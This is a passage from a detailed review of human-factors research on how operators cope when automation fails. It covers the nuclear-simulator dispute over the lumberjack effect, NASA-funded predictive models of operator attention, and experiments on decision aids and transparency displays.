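3. The reactor shut down automatically, which opened the relief valves again, and the crew had to deal with the stuck valve once more.

The four versions of the scenario had different stuck valves and different disturbances, and the researchers assigned them to the four conditions at random.

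The degree of automation made no significant difference to how quickly the crews responded, how well they handled the failure or how heavy they found the workload. Situation awareness rose with more automation, the opposite of the prediction. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the slides of a 2018 talk by Jamieson and Skraaning, reports a borderline overall difference in awareness (*p* = .05) and a clearer result from a test for a steady rise (*p* = .01).

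As the automation increased, however, the operators rated their cooperation with it lower and reported more out-of-the-loop difficulty in carrying out the procedures. Both differences were statistically significant.

The slides also describe an earlier experiment in a French simulator, where automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on how people handled failures. The test was weak. The statistics imply only six participants, most of them engineers rather than licensed operators, who worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures.

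### What failed in the experiment

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in the same issue of the journal with *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They first objected that the wrong component had failed. The relief valve stuck, but the procedure system, whose degree of automation varied, kept working. Software that helps people manage a fault could easily help them more as it becomes more automated.

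Skraaning and Jamieson answered that the stuck valve had also stopped the procedure system, which could not carry out its next step until the valve closed. Mica Endsley, who sided with Wickens on almost everything else, disagreed with him here and thought the fault represented many real automation failures well.

The objection limits what the experiment shows, because it tested crews whose software stopped for a visible reason. The experiment provides little evidence about software that gives wrong advice. But the original evidence is also narrow. The nine experiments on return to manual control measured what happened after the automation broke down completely and the person had to do the whole task. Flight 447's autopilot handed over control in roughly this way, but FirstEnergy's alarms failed silently, and Uber's software kept driving with a wrong prediction.

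Skraaning and Jamieson have since argued that researchers study too few kinds of failure. They are particularly interested in what they call systemic failures, in which sound automation goes wrong because of something connected to it, such as a faulty sensor. Kanaan and Donmez sorted 93 studies of automated driving by type of failure and found only two that had used a systemic failure.

### Whether the crews were surprised

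In 2024 another journal published 15 commentaries on Skraaning and Jamieson's ideas about automation failure, and Endsley used hers to criticise the nuclear experiment. She pointed out that every scenario included a stuck relief valve, so the crews could hardly have been surprised after the first one. The researchers had also not reported whether performance changed between the first and last scenarios.

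Skraaning and Jamieson replied that the crews had not simply learned the answer. Some never discovered that they should close the block valve, and others found the solution in one scenario but were slow to use it in the next. The researchers had also randomised the order of the conditions, which is a standard precaution.

This shows that the task stayed difficult, but crews can struggle to fix a problem even when they expect one. The experiment therefore tested how well crews manage a failure more than how well they notice an unexpected one. At Three Mile Island, the same fault did not follow a half-hour of valve tests.

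Shayne Loft, a psychologist at the University of Western Australia, wrote in his commentary that most laboratory studies, including many of his own, also present several failures in one session, and that only a handful examine the response to a single failure. If the lumberjack effect is largest for first failures, as Wickens's account suggests, both sides may have underestimated it.

### Measuring what the crews knew

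The questionnaire used to measure awareness drew the most criticism. After each scenario, operators rated eight plant measurements, such as a pressure or a water level, by how important they had been. The researchers scored each rating as agreeing or disagreeing with experts' ratings.

Wickens and colleagues objected that an operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. A good operator might also rate the measurements correctly from general knowledge of the plant. Endsley added that the crew may have worked out what had happened by the end of a scenario, so the scores may not reflect what they knew when they needed to know it.

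In their defence, Skraaning and Jamieson said that no measure of situation awareness has been properly validated for process control. They said the questionnaire grew out of an eye-tracking method whose scores had correlated with an established awareness test in two studies. They had not wanted to stop the simulator to ask questions, because this disrupts the work. These are good reasons for trying the questionnaire, but a correlation for the eye-tracking method does not validate the questionnaire. Loft, who was sympathetic to the experiment, also doubted that the ratings measured awareness during the failure.

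The critics are right about this, and the finding that awareness rose is the weakest part of the nuclear study. But the same criticism applies to the meta-analysis, which combined tests of what people knew with indirect signs, such as following wrong advice or failing to respond when the automation missed something. These signs are failures of performance that can have causes other than poor awareness, so an average that includes them cannot show that lost awareness causes poor performance.

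Endsley also argued that greater awareness with more automation would not seriously undermine the lumberjack effect. Automation can free people to take in more information until other tasks compete for their attention, and she thought these crews had no other tasks. Skraaning and Jamieson said she was wrong about the crews, who had to deal with several developing problems at once. Endsley's explanation is reasonable, but if the theory is compatible with awareness either rising or falling as automation increases, measuring awareness no longer tests it.

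### The operators' own ratings

Wickens and colleagues thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had played down the ratings in which operators reported more difficulty with more automation. Loft agreed that experienced operators' opinions deserve weight, because these operators may sense that an arrangement would fail them in harder conditions. Skraaning and Jamieson suggested that the operators may simply have disliked unfamiliar automation.

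The ratings are a good reason to look harder for a problem, but not good evidence that performance suffers. Endsley herself has cited research showing that people's ratings of their own situation awareness barely match their measured awareness, which is a reason to doubt such ratings even when they agree with the theory.

### Eight crews

Both replies said that the experiment was too small. Each condition produced only eight measurements of crew performance. With eight crews, a simple comparison of two conditions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the differences between the conditions, which is a very large effect. The experiment would probably have missed a moderate effect, which could still matter a great deal in a nuclear plant.

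The awareness scores and ratings came from individual operators, about 22 of them judging by the statistics, so differences in them were more likely to reach significance. This may be why the experiment found differences in these measures but none in what crews did. Members of the same crew influence each other, though, so 22 operators provide less information than 22 independent people would.

Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusions in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). They had added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments and again found no effect on response time (*p* = .78) or task performance (*p* = .70). They estimated the statistical power of this analysis at .94, meaning a 94 percent chance of detecting an effect of the size they had assumed. This larger analysis is the best answer to Endsley's complaint about sample size, and Endsley did not address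 it in that criticism. It makes a large effect in this setting unlikely but does not rule out a smaller one.

A high *p* value does not show that an effect is absent. Loft recommended Bayesian statistics, which can express how strongly the data favour no effect over an effect of a given size. Skraaning and Jamieson worried that the result would depend on the researchers' prior beliefs. Researchers can deal with much of this problem by reporting the result for several starting assumptions.

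Small samples affect the older evidence too. Endsley pointed out that two of the experiments that seemed to contradict the lumberjack effect were very small: one had six participants, and the other had three in each condition. Their results were in the predicted direction but not significant (*p* = .16 and .07), and the meta-analysis scored them as showing no such effect. This scoring method probably hid some real effects. It also gave full weight to any small experiment that happened to reach significance, and such experiments tend to exaggerate the size of an effect.

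### The missing comparison with routine work

The lumberjack effect is a trade-off between routine performance and performance when automation fails. Wickens and colleagues pointed out that the nuclear experiment did not measure routine performance. Without that measure, the experiment cannot show whether the more automated procedures helped the crews in ordinary work. If the procedures made little difference there, they might not have made much difference when something failed.

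This is a fair objection to any claim that the experiment refutes the whole theory, but researchers can still look only at failures to test whether more automation makes them worse. Endsley and Esin Kiris's 1995 study, one of the nine experiments behind the meta-analysis's result, did this. It contributed one of the strongest negative correlations, −.84, and the meta-analysis has no routine-performance score for it either.

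### Whether "degree of automation" describes real systems

Jamieson and Skraaning raise a more basic doubt about whether realistic scenarios can be reliably ranked by level of automation. In a 1998 Halden experiment, experts had classified six realistic nuclear scenarios this way. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to check the classifications by measuring how many automatic devices had acted, for how long, and how often operators had replaced them. They could justify almost any ranking, depending on the formula they applied to these measures.

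Practitioners have had similar trouble with levels of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning quote a US aviation working group which found that several airlines had defined fixed levels for their pilots and then abandoned them. Pilots choose autopilot, thrust and navigation functions in many combinations that do not fit on a single scale. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found the levels useful, and nobody said yes.

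The meta-analysis avoids most of this problem because it ranks systems only within the same experiment, where the researchers designed one to be more automated than another. But when a designer chooses between two real systems, each may be more automated than the other in some respects, and then the lumberjack effect doesn't predict how they will compare.

### Where the dispute leaves the effect

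Endsley's broadest defence of the lumberjack effect is that more automation only makes trouble more likely, so a few experiments without trouble do not disprove the effect. Skraaning and Jamieson reply that the model's prediction is universal, and that its supporters should either demonstrate it in realistic settings or say where it does not apply.

Endsley is right that a single null result cannot refute a tendency. But good displays, few competing tasks or the type of work may weaken this tendency, so any claim about it needs an estimate of its size in each case. Otherwise there is always some reason to discount a null result. Two specialists at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission shared the concern that simple laboratory experiments generally do not predict how people work with automation in complex process control.

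Recent laboratory work still supports the basic prediction. In a simulated air traffic control task, Natalie Griffiths and colleagues (2025) gave participants either a lower or a higher degree of automation for preventing conflicts between aircraft. When the automation missed a conflict, participants with the higher degree took longer to resolve it. Participants in both groups resolved fewer of the missed conflicts when the workload or fatigue they reported during the task was higher than usual for them. An employer might therefore be able to predict a poor takeover before the automation fails, although nobody has yet shown this with professional operators.

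The lumberjack effect is therefore reasonably well supported for people with a few hours' training whose automation suddenly stops. It is unproven for expert crews, and the nuclear experiment suggests that it can be small. Designers should not assume that a less automated system will be safer in an emergency, or that professional operators are immune to the lumberjack effect.

### Why accident lists cannot settle the question

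Endsley also argues that the problem occurs outside the laboratory, with experienced operators, and sometimes kills people. She classified 26 aviation accidents and incidents listed in Gawron's *Automation in Aviation* (2019), a report for the research organisation MITRE. She judged that 58 percent involved crews who were out of the loop or had lost situation awareness, 27 percent involved confusion about the automation, and 36 percent involved difficulty operating it. Some events fell into more than one group.

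The list is good evidence that these problems happen to professional pilots. It is much less useful for judging how often they happen, because the events were chosen as cases where automation or its use had caused trouble. Gawron presents them as examples, most of them from an earlier government review of human-factors problems on the flight deck. All but two date from 1972 to 1996.

Such a list usually leaves out errors that crews correct quickly, as two of the events illustrate. In June 1990 the pilot of an Airbus A320 approaching San Diego set a descent of 3,000 feet per minute when he wanted an angle of 3 degrees. The crew caught the error, but only after the aircraft had dropped well below its proper path. The 1992 Strasbourg crash probably began with the same mistake. Other crews may have made it and corrected it within seconds, and nobody would have had a reason to write a report.

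To find out whether more automation makes failures more dangerous, one has to divide the number of failures that ended badly by the number of all failures, including those that crews handled well. Suppose, for illustration, that two fleets have these records:

| | Less automated fleet | More automated fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Automation failures | 1,000 | 100 |
| Failures the crew handled safely | 990 | 95 |
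| Accidents | 10 | 5 |
| Accidents per 100 failures | 1 | 5 |

An accident list would show ten events for the first fleet and five for the second, so the more automated fleet would look safer. But each failure in that fleet is five times as likely to end in an accident, as the lumberjack effect predicts. If its crews had handled 99 of the 100 failures safely, the two fleets would be equally dangerous per failure. Accident counts alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

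Successful recoveries are therefore as important to study as crashes. *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation* (Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj, 2023) examines 14 airline accidents in which the crew prevented the worst outcome. In one, Qantas flight 72 in 2008, false data led an A330's flight computers to push the nose down twice, and the pilots regained control and landed. The study found that crews often succeeded by departing from a standard procedure that did not fit the situation, or by finding a new solution through trial and error.

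These cases show that experienced people can cope with failures nobody had prepared them for. But the researchers chose the cases for their good outcomes, so they are as selective as a list of crashes. Sarter and colleagues called for data on how crews cope in daily operations, where most successful recoveries go unrecorded. The 13 flights that lost their airspeed readings before flight 447 are closer to such data, because investigators looked for similar failures regardless of outcome. Most of those crews coped with the failure. But all 13 flights were on A330s or A340s with much the same automation, so they don't show whether crews with less automation would have coped better.

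## How Sebok and Wickens model the response to an unexpected failure

Designers of a new system have to decide how much to automate before they have any record of its failures. In 2017, Angelia Sebok and Christopher Wickens of the engineering company Alion Science and Technology described three NASA-funded computer tools that predict how operators will respond when automation unexpectedly fails. The evidence for the tools comes from expert ratings and simulator experiments, not from real catastrophes.

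Sebok and Wickens largely assume the lumberjack effect, basing it on the 2014 meta-analysis. In one of their tools, the more automated the system is, the more slowly the simulated operator responds to a failure. If the effect is small for expert crews, as the Norwegian nuclear experiment suggests it can be, the tool will overestimate how much automation slows their response. Sebok and Wickens also treat lost situation awareness as the main reason people cope worse. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, acknowledged that the evidence for this loss was weak and that a correlation did not establish the cause.

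### The noticing model

All three tools use a model called NSEEV, which stands for noticing, salience, effort, expectancy and value. It simulates an eye moving around a workplace such as a cockpit, and it calculates how strongly each area attracts the next look:

attraction = salience − effort + expectancy + value

Salience is how much something stands out, for example because it flashes or contrasts with its background. Effort is the work of moving the eyes or head, which increases with distance from where the person is looking. Expectancy depends on how often something changes in an area, because people look more often at an instrument that moves constantly than at one that rarely moves. Value is the importance of a task multiplied by the relevance of the area to that task. Modellers can give the four factors different weights.

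To predict whether an operator will notice an event, such as a warning light, the modeller adds it to the scene while the simulated eye is scanning. The eye looks at two places per second, and if it does not reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the model counts the event as missed. People who do not notice a visual change within five to ten seconds will probably not notice it at all, which psychologists call change blindness. The result depends partly on where the eye is when the event begins, so modellers run the simulation many times and count the misses.

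For example, an autopilot might change mode without a command from the pilot during an approach to an airport. The only sign is a change of a few letters on a small panel above the main flight display. The new letters have the same size and colour as the old ones, so their salience is low. Expectancy is also low because the pilot did not ask for the change. The pilot is looking through the window for the runway, so checking the panel takes more effort than it would from the main display. The mode has a high value because it determines what the aircraft will do next, but the runway and the altitude are also important and change constantly. The simulated eye therefore moves mostly between the window and the main instruments, and it may not reach the panel in time.

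In 7.5 seconds a pilot looks at 15 places. If each look had an independent one in twenty chance of landing on the panel, the pilot would have a 46 percent chance of never looking at it. The actual model is more complicated, but this calculation shows how a pilot who never stops scanning can still miss a change. A flashing border would make the letters more salient, and moving the panel closer to the pilot's line of sight would reduce the effort of looking at it. A pilot who had seen this mode change in training might also look for it.

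### How often pilots miss the unexpected

In *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, Wickens and colleagues compared the noticing model with pooled results from 25 flight simulator datasets. Pilots missed 32 percent of the unexpected events, which included aircraft on the runway and warning lights in the cockpit.

When the event was outside the window, pilots missed 50 percent of first failures but only 23 percent of later ones. For events inside the cockpit, they missed 41 percent in both cases, which surprised the researchers. Pilots flying with a "highway in the sky", another name for the tunnel display that Wickens discussed in 1995, missed 55 percent of totally unexpected events outside the window, compared with 33 percent without it. This difference supports Wickens's argument that the best display for following a path can be worse in an emergency more directly than Prevett's experiment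 did, because that experiment only measured what pilots knew about their surroundings.

The researchers then used the noticing model to predict the miss rate in six conditions. All six predictions were within 14 percentage points of the pooled results, and four were within 7. The correlation between predicted and actual rates was .73. They had already adjusted the model to fit an earlier experiment on noticing mode changes. They acknowledged that their only firm basis for the 7.5-second limit was that it fitted that experiment best and gave the best correlation with the pooled data, so the pooled data were not a completely independent test of the model.

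The model was least accurate in predicting the effect of surprise. For failures outside the window, it predicted that pilots would miss about 10 percentage points more first failures than later ones, but the actual difference was 27 points. Part of the gap may have arisen because more of the first-failure studies used the tunnel display. The researchers also suggested that a first failure may differ in kind from later ones, which would be a serious problem for a model that treats it as only slightly less expected.

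They nevertheless applied the model to future air traffic procedures. It predicted that pilots who had to monitor a traffic display to keep their distance from other aircraft would miss 52 percent of totally unexpected events outside the window, and 83 percent if they were also dealing with an engine failure. These predictions are for a single pilot, so they probably overstate the risk for an airline crew.

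### Rating flight management systems

The Automation Design Advisor Tool (ADAT) checks flight management systems for weaknesses. A designer copies the layout of the displays and controls into the tool and describes how pilots use them. ADAT gives traffic-light ratings for the layout, the procedures, the complexity of the modes, how noticeable changes are, and whether terms are meaningful or easily confused. When it finds a problem, it links to summaries of relevant research.

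The noticing model supplies the rating for changes. The complexity rating is about whether pilots will understand the system. It depends on how many modes there are, how they interact, whether the automation can change mode without a command, and what pilots see after a mode change. Pilots learn more from a picture of the new flight path than from a three-letter code whose consequences they have to remember.

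Five raters, four trained in human factors and one a professional pilot, used ADAT to compare three systems. They rated a commercial system with known problems lowest, a newer design intended to correct such problems higher, and a design by human-factors specialists highest. Experts had predicted this order.

This is a weak test, because a tool that ranked three designs at random would get the order right one time in six. It is also partly circular, because the specialists had designed their system to be less complex and easier to use, and ADAT rates such designs higher. The test suggests that ADAT applies accepted design principles sensibly, but it did not measure how any pilot responded to a failure.

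### A robotic arm on the wrong path

Astronauts on the International Space Station use a robotic arm for inspections and repairs. They steer it with joysticks and watch it through windows and cameras, often from awkward angles. The arm can hit the structures around it. A tool called MIDAS-FAST connects a simulated operator to a NASA simulator of such an arm. Sebok, Wickens and colleagues write in *MIDAS-FAST* that the tool predicts the operator's actions, gaze, workload, situation awareness and response to an automation failure.

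The data for checking the tool came from an experiment by Li, Wickens and colleagues (2014). Thirty-six people each used one of three kinds of control to move a simulated arm over a table to a target. They had several hours of practice and then six trials in which everything worked. On the seventh, they received wrong coordinates, and the alarm for nearby hazards also failed.

| Control | Normal trials | Seventh trial |
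|---|---|---|
| Manual | The participant steers to given coordinates | The coordinates are wrong |
| Guidance line | An orange line shows the recommended path, and the participant steers along it | The line leads into the table |
| Autopilot | The arm follows the orange line by itself | The autopilot follows the line towards the table |

In normal trials, performance improved and workload fell as the automation moved to a later stage. When the automation failed, the consequences were severe. Li and colleagues concluded that a medium stage was preferable, because it gave enough help in routine work and avoided the worst outcomes in a failure. In his 2021 talk, Wickens said that the guidance line had improved on manual control and did minimal harm when it was wrong. The autopilot made the arm faster and more accurate in normal trials but led to the most collisions and near misses in the seventh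 trial.

The comparison between the line and manual control offers limited reassurance, because the participants steering by hand also had wrong information. It shows that a wrong line was little worse than wrong coordinates. The experiment also cannot separate the effects of automating the choice of action from those of automating the action itself, because the autopilot did both. The autopilot's failure was still realistic because, like Uber's software in Tempe, it kept operating on wrong information and the person had to discover the error.

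In MIDAS-FAST, the autopilot result occurs because people look at the arm's path less when it moves smoothly. A person steering by hand keeps making and correcting small errors, so the display showing the path changes often. Under autopilot, the display changes less and the operator has less reason to expect a failure. Both factors lower the expectancy term in the noticing model. The simulated operator therefore looks at the display less often, takes longer to find the deviation, and has less time to stop the arm.

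In *Validating a Model of Automation Supporting the Robotic Arm Controller*, Wickens, Sebok and colleagues (2013) had already reported that the model's predictions for failures agreed with participants' behaviour. The later papers give the correlation as .97. In the graph Wickens showed in 2021, the correlation is based on three points, one for each kind of control.

In the same graph, people did worse than the model predicted. Wickens explained, "The eyeball is attending. The mindball is not." In the model, an operator who looks at the right place will notice the problem. But people can look at a display without taking in what it shows, just as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without thinking about them.

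### A decision aid that gives no advice

On a long space mission, messages to and from Earth take so long that astronauts or automation will have to do work that ground staff do now. NASA wanted to know how a tired astronaut would cope if the automation failed. The Space Performance Research Integration Tool (S-PRINT) divides the astronaut's work into small tasks, each with a range of likely times and error rates, and simulates how they fit together. If automation fails in the simulation, the tool increases the task times.

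Sebok, Wickens and Sargent explain in *Development, Testing, and Validation of a Model-Based Tool to Predict Operator Responses* how the tool calculates the operator's delay in responding to a failure. It adds equally weighted penalties for a high degree of automation, high reliability, and a failure that triggers no alert. The 2017 paper also considers whether a decision aid has given wrong advice or no advice.

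Weighting the factors equally keeps the tool simple, but there is no obvious reason why they should matter equally or why their effects should be additive. A missing alert might do little harm if the automation is so unreliable that the operator checks it constantly, but a great deal if it has worked perfectly for years.

S-PRINT also accounts for fatigue. Just after waking, the simulated astronaut performs 35 percent worse than when rested, recovers half of that loss in 15 minutes and the rest in half an hour. Poor sleep beforehand makes the initial drop larger. One of the volunteers at NASA's Johnson Space Center who tried an early version got identical results for very different levels of fatigue. The developers realised that users could easily confuse the menu for creating sleep histories with the one for selecting them, so they moved the menus to separate tabs.

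Wickens, Vieanne and colleagues, in *Visual attention allocation between robotic arm and environmental process control*, describe the experiment used to check S-PRINT. The participants were 54 or 56 engineering students and psychology graduate students (the paper gives both figures). They operated the robotic arm, either by hand or with an autopilot, while monitoring a system that controlled the air in a spacecraft cabin. They had about two hours of practice.

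In each of the first six trials, the air system developed a fault, such as a leak or a stuck valve, and a decision aid diagnosed it and explained how to repair it. On the seventh trial, the aid still indicated a fault but gave no diagnosis or advice. Nobody had told the participants that this could happen. Participants with the autopilot had spent 73 percent of their time looking at the air system while repairing the previous fault, and this rose to 83 percent when the aid gave no diagnosis.

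S-PRINT predicted how long participants would take to detect the fault and to complete the repair in four conditions, with the aid present or missing and with the arm under manual or automatic control. The correlations between the predicted and actual times were .99 for detection and .88 for repair.

The participants' fault was easier to notice than the one FirstEnergy's operators faced, because the aid still signalled it, whereas FirstEnergy's alarms stopped without any sign. The participants also knew that the advice was missing. Wrong advice is more dangerous in one respect, because the operator may follow it. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared missing advice with wrong advice, and Sebok and colleagues report that people tended to follow wrong but plausible guidance. S-PRINT can simulate wrong advice, but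 its predicted detection and repair times were checked only for missing advice.

### A model changed to fit its test

The cabin experiment also tested the part of S-PRINT that predicts how overloaded people divide their time between tasks. Originally, the model scored a task's attractiveness as priority plus interest plus salience minus difficulty, so people were supposed to prefer easy tasks. But the participants spent more time on the harder task, and its priority seemed to make little difference. Wickens and colleagues therefore dropped priority and changed the sign of difficulty:

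attractiveness = interest + salience + difficulty

The new formula accounted for 96 percent of the variation in attention across eight conditions. That would be much more impressive if they had chosen the formula beforehand. Each of the four factors could have counted in favour of a task, against it or not at all, which allows 80 different formulas even with equal weights. The model also made only six different predictions for the eight conditions, because it could not distinguish the sixth trial from the seventh until the fault appeared.

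Revising a model after a failed prediction is legitimate, and this change has a reasonable explanation, which is that people may prefer to start with an easy task but find a difficult one harder to leave. The new formula then needs to be tested on data that were not used to develop it. In a replication of an earlier task-switching experiment that added eye tracking, difficulty again affected how people switched, but interest and priority did not have the predicted effects on where they looked.

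Sebok and colleagues wrote that the validation study also gave them an opportunity to improve the model. It is unclear whether the correlations of .99 and .88 were calculated before or after any such improvement. If they were calculated after, they show how well the model could fit the data, which is easier than predicting the data.

### What the correlations can show

With only a few points, high correlations often arise by chance. The table gives the probability that predictions unrelated to the results would produce a correlation as strong as .97 or stronger, in either direction, under the usual statistical assumptions.

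| What the model predicted | Points | Correlation | Two-tailed *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events missed in flight simulators | 6 | .73 | .10 |
| Failures missed with the robotic arm | 3 | .97 | .16 |
| Time to detect a cabin-air fault | 4 | .99 | .01 |
| Time to repair a cabin-air fault | 4 | .88 | .12 |

Only the detection result passes the usual .05 significance threshold. A correlation would have to be about .997 to pass with three data points, or .95 with four. Even on a one-tailed test, the robotic arm and repair time results would miss the threshold, with p values of about .08 and .06.

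These figures are a reason to doubt how well the model is supported, but not to doubt the experiments. Each point is an average over several people, and an experiment with 36 participants can show that an autopilot made failures worse even if three points are too few to test a model of why it did.

A much cruder model might have done nearly as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 30 percent of people hit the table under manual control, 35 percent with the guidance line and 80 percent with the autopilot. Numbering the three conditions 1, 2 and 3 would give a correlation of .91 with those percentages, without simulating any eye movements. To show that the noticing model adds something, researchers would have to compare it with a simple rule like this in enough conditions for their predictions to differ.

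Correlation also ignores the size of the error. If a model predicted collision rates of 10, 20 and 40 percent and the actual rates were 20, 40 and 80 percent, the correlation would be 1. A designer could use the model to pick the safest of the three systems, but not to judge whether that system was safe enough, because its actual collision rate would be twice the prediction. This is a practical concern because the people in the robotic-arm experiment did worse than predicted.

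The most convincing test would be to predict how operators will respond to failures of a new system before anyone has collected the data. No one appears to have tested the three complete tools this way, and the published checks come from the projects that built them. The scanning part of the noticing model has been used more widely. For example, *The Validity of the SEEV Model as a Process Measure* applies it to anaesthetists during a simulated intubation, the insertion of a breathing tube. But the scanning part predicts where people look, and doing that well does not guarantee a good prediction of what they do when automation fails.

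Sebok and Wickens knew that their evidence was incomplete. They wrote that it is practically impossible to validate every prediction of a model that makes so many, and they advised researchers to test the ones that matter most to users. In 2009, Wickens and colleagues had argued that such models can often identify poor designs and reduce the number of options to test with real pilots. The evidence supports using the models that way, but not as a replacement for a simulator test when a failure could kill someone.

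### Four options for designers

Sebok and Wickens suggest four ways to deal with the risk that more automation will make failures worse:

- **Accept the risk** where failures are cheap, as with a photocopier.
- **Automate less** where the expected harm from failures outweighs the extra work for the operator, for example by automating the diagnosis and leaving the decision to a person.
- **Improve the displays** so that operators can follow what is happening without much mental effort.
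- **Train operators on failures**, preferably by letting them experience one in a simulator, so that they learn that the automation is imperfect.

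## Displays, alarms and how much to automate

Two of Sebok and Wickens's four options change the system instead of the operator: automating less and improving the displays. Designers can also have the automation periodically return tasks to the operator, make alarms signal their own failure, warn people earlier, or build systems that reach a safe state without human help.

### Automating less

If people cope badly because automation has taken over their decisions, designers can give some of those decisions back. Endsley and Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment in which people made navigation decisions either on their own or with an expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules. Depending on the group, the system recommended a choice, carried out its choice if the person agreed, carried it out unless the person objected, or acted alone. Then the system failed, and everyone had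 to decide unaided.

Endsley and Kiris found that people took longer to make decisions after losing the automated system, and that these delays were associated with poorer situation awareness. They thought the main cause was the change from making decisions to watching the system make them. They concluded that awareness depended heavily on how much control a person kept. Other researchers have cited the study as support for intermediate levels of automation.

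But intermediate levels of automation do not all have the same effect. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found the greatest slowdown in the group whose system acted with the person's consent, an intermediate level that only asks the person to approve a choice. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people doing a simulated control task had the most trouble returning to manual work if the automation had been carrying out the actions.

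Manzey's own experiment shows more clearly what a lower degree of automation protects. Fifty-six engineering students supervised the simulated life-support system of a space capsule. When something broke, they had to identify the fault, order the right repair, and control the affected part by hand during the minute the repair took. One group of 14 had no aid. Of the other three groups, one had an aid that diagnosed the fault, the second had an aid that also listed the necessary actions, and the third had an aid that also carried them out once the person confirmed.

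While the aids were right, people using them diagnosed almost every fault correctly, compared with 91 percent for the group without one.

| | Aid diagnoses | Aid also advises | Aid also acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to order the right repair | 28.3 s | 28.5 s | 20.9 s |
| Average time that oxygen was out of range | 143 s | 138 s | 103 s |
| People who followed the first wrong diagnosis | 6 of 14 | 7 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

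The first two rows show why a lower degree of automation helps less in routine use. The person has to remember the right actions, or at least enter them, while the most automated aid performs them at once. Handling every ordinary fault therefore takes more time and effort, but the person has an advantage in the rare cases when the aid fails.

However, some of the time saved probably came from reduced checking, which makes a wrong diagnosis dangerous. All three aids gave the same diagnoses, but Manzey and colleagues concluded that people with the most automated aid accepted them sooner. On the most complex faults, these people also skipped more of the necessary checks. Confirming a plan may also take less time than choosing a repair from a menu, which would explain part of the saving.

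In the last session, when everyone worked by hand, the students whose aids had only diagnosed or advised controlled the oxygen better than at the start, thanks to practice. Those whose aid had acted for them did slightly worse than at the start. The evidence for this difference is weak, because the researchers found it by pooling the two less automated groups. No group became worse at diagnosing faults.

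Less automated aids did not protect people significantly better against a wrong diagnosis, although groups of 14 are too small to rule out a moderate difference. Across the three aids, 18 of 42 people followed the first wrong diagnosis, while 13 of the 14 people working by hand diagnosed the same fault correctly. All three aids made the diagnosis, so leaving the repairs to people kept them in practice mainly at repairs. Designers who want operators to catch wrong diagnoses have to keep them involved in diagnosing.

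Manzey and colleagues describe a 2001 experiment with pilots in which the degree of automation had a clearer effect. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder gave the pilots one of two aids for dealing with ice in flight. One identified where the ice was forming, and the other also recommended a response. Both aids helped when they were right, but pilots with a wrong aid did worse than with none, especially if it recommended a response.

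An experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in 2002 had the opposite result. People whose aid acted unless they vetoed it spent longer checking its diagnoses and coped better when it failed. But this aid always waited a fixed time before acting, so they gained nothing by accepting a diagnosis quickly. The comparison between the aids is therefore unfair, but it suggests that a designer could encourage checking by removing the reward for speed.

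### Whether transparency is a free lunch

Transparency means showing people what the automation is doing, why, and on what data, without changing how much is automated. In his 2021 talk, Wickens argued that automating less was "no free lunch", since it reduces both the harm from failures and the benefit in routine work. If people cope badly with failures because they have lost situation awareness, a display that restores it should help them without making routine work worse, which Wickens suggested might be a free lunch.

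He based the suggestion on experiments that Fitri Trapsilawati ran for her doctorate in Singapore. Air traffic controllers have to keep aircraft a minimum distance apart. Their radar shows the aircraft from above, with altitudes only as numbers, so they have to picture climbs and descents. In the experiments, an aid proposed a manoeuvre whenever two aircraft were going to get too close, and the controller could accept or reject it. Some controllers also had a vertical display, which drew an aircraft's altitude along its route.

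Trapsilawati, Chen and colleagues (2021) report in *Integration of conflict resolution automation and vertical situation display* that while the aid worked, controllers resolved conflicts 13.7 percent better with it than by hand, and their workload was 46.4 percent lower.

To test a failure, the researchers made one of the five suggestions in a session wrong. The suggested manoeuvre avoided the immediate conflict but sent the aircraft towards another one, and the aid gave no advice about this new conflict. It had made no mistakes during training. Trapsilawati, Wickens and colleagues (2017), in *Transparency and Conflict Resolution Automation Reliability*, give these success rates for professional controllers:

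| | Aid correct | Aid's first failure |
|---|---|---|
| With the vertical display | 97.5% | 90% |
| Without it | 95% | 70% |

These percentages come from very few people. Wickens's figure of 48 participants combines two experiments. The statistics in the 2017 paper are consistent with ten controllers who had the display and ten who didn't, so on the first failure nine of ten succeeded with it and seven of ten without it. A difference of two controllers could easily arise by chance (Fisher's exact test, *p* = .58).

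Trapsilawati and colleagues tested each group's fall separately and found that the 25-point fall without the display was significant, but the 7.5-point fall with it was not. This does not show that the two falls differed. The tests also treated each group's 50 trials as independent, although each controller contributed five of them.

It is also unclear why the display might have helped. Controllers who had it answered 73 percent of questions about the traffic correctly, and those without it 59 percent, a borderline difference (*p* = .059). But the display helped about as much when controllers worked by hand, so the researchers could not attribute the better recovery to a gain in awareness. The simplest explanation is that the display gave controllers a good picture of altitude, which they had lacked and which is useful with or without automation. The display showed the data behind the aid's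 advice but not the aid's reasons, so the study tested only part of transparency.

Showing people more information does not always help them. Trapsilawati and Chen (2017), in *Effects of Information Availability on Workload and Situation Awareness*, compared three groups of controllers. Those with no extra display answered 59 percent of the awareness questions correctly, and those with a vertical display, which showed altitude, answered 72 percent correctly. The third group had a fuller display that added speed, position and rate of climb, but scored 57 percent, about the same as the group with no extra display. The researchers suspected information overload. If they were right, transparency does have a drawback, because people need time to read the extra information.

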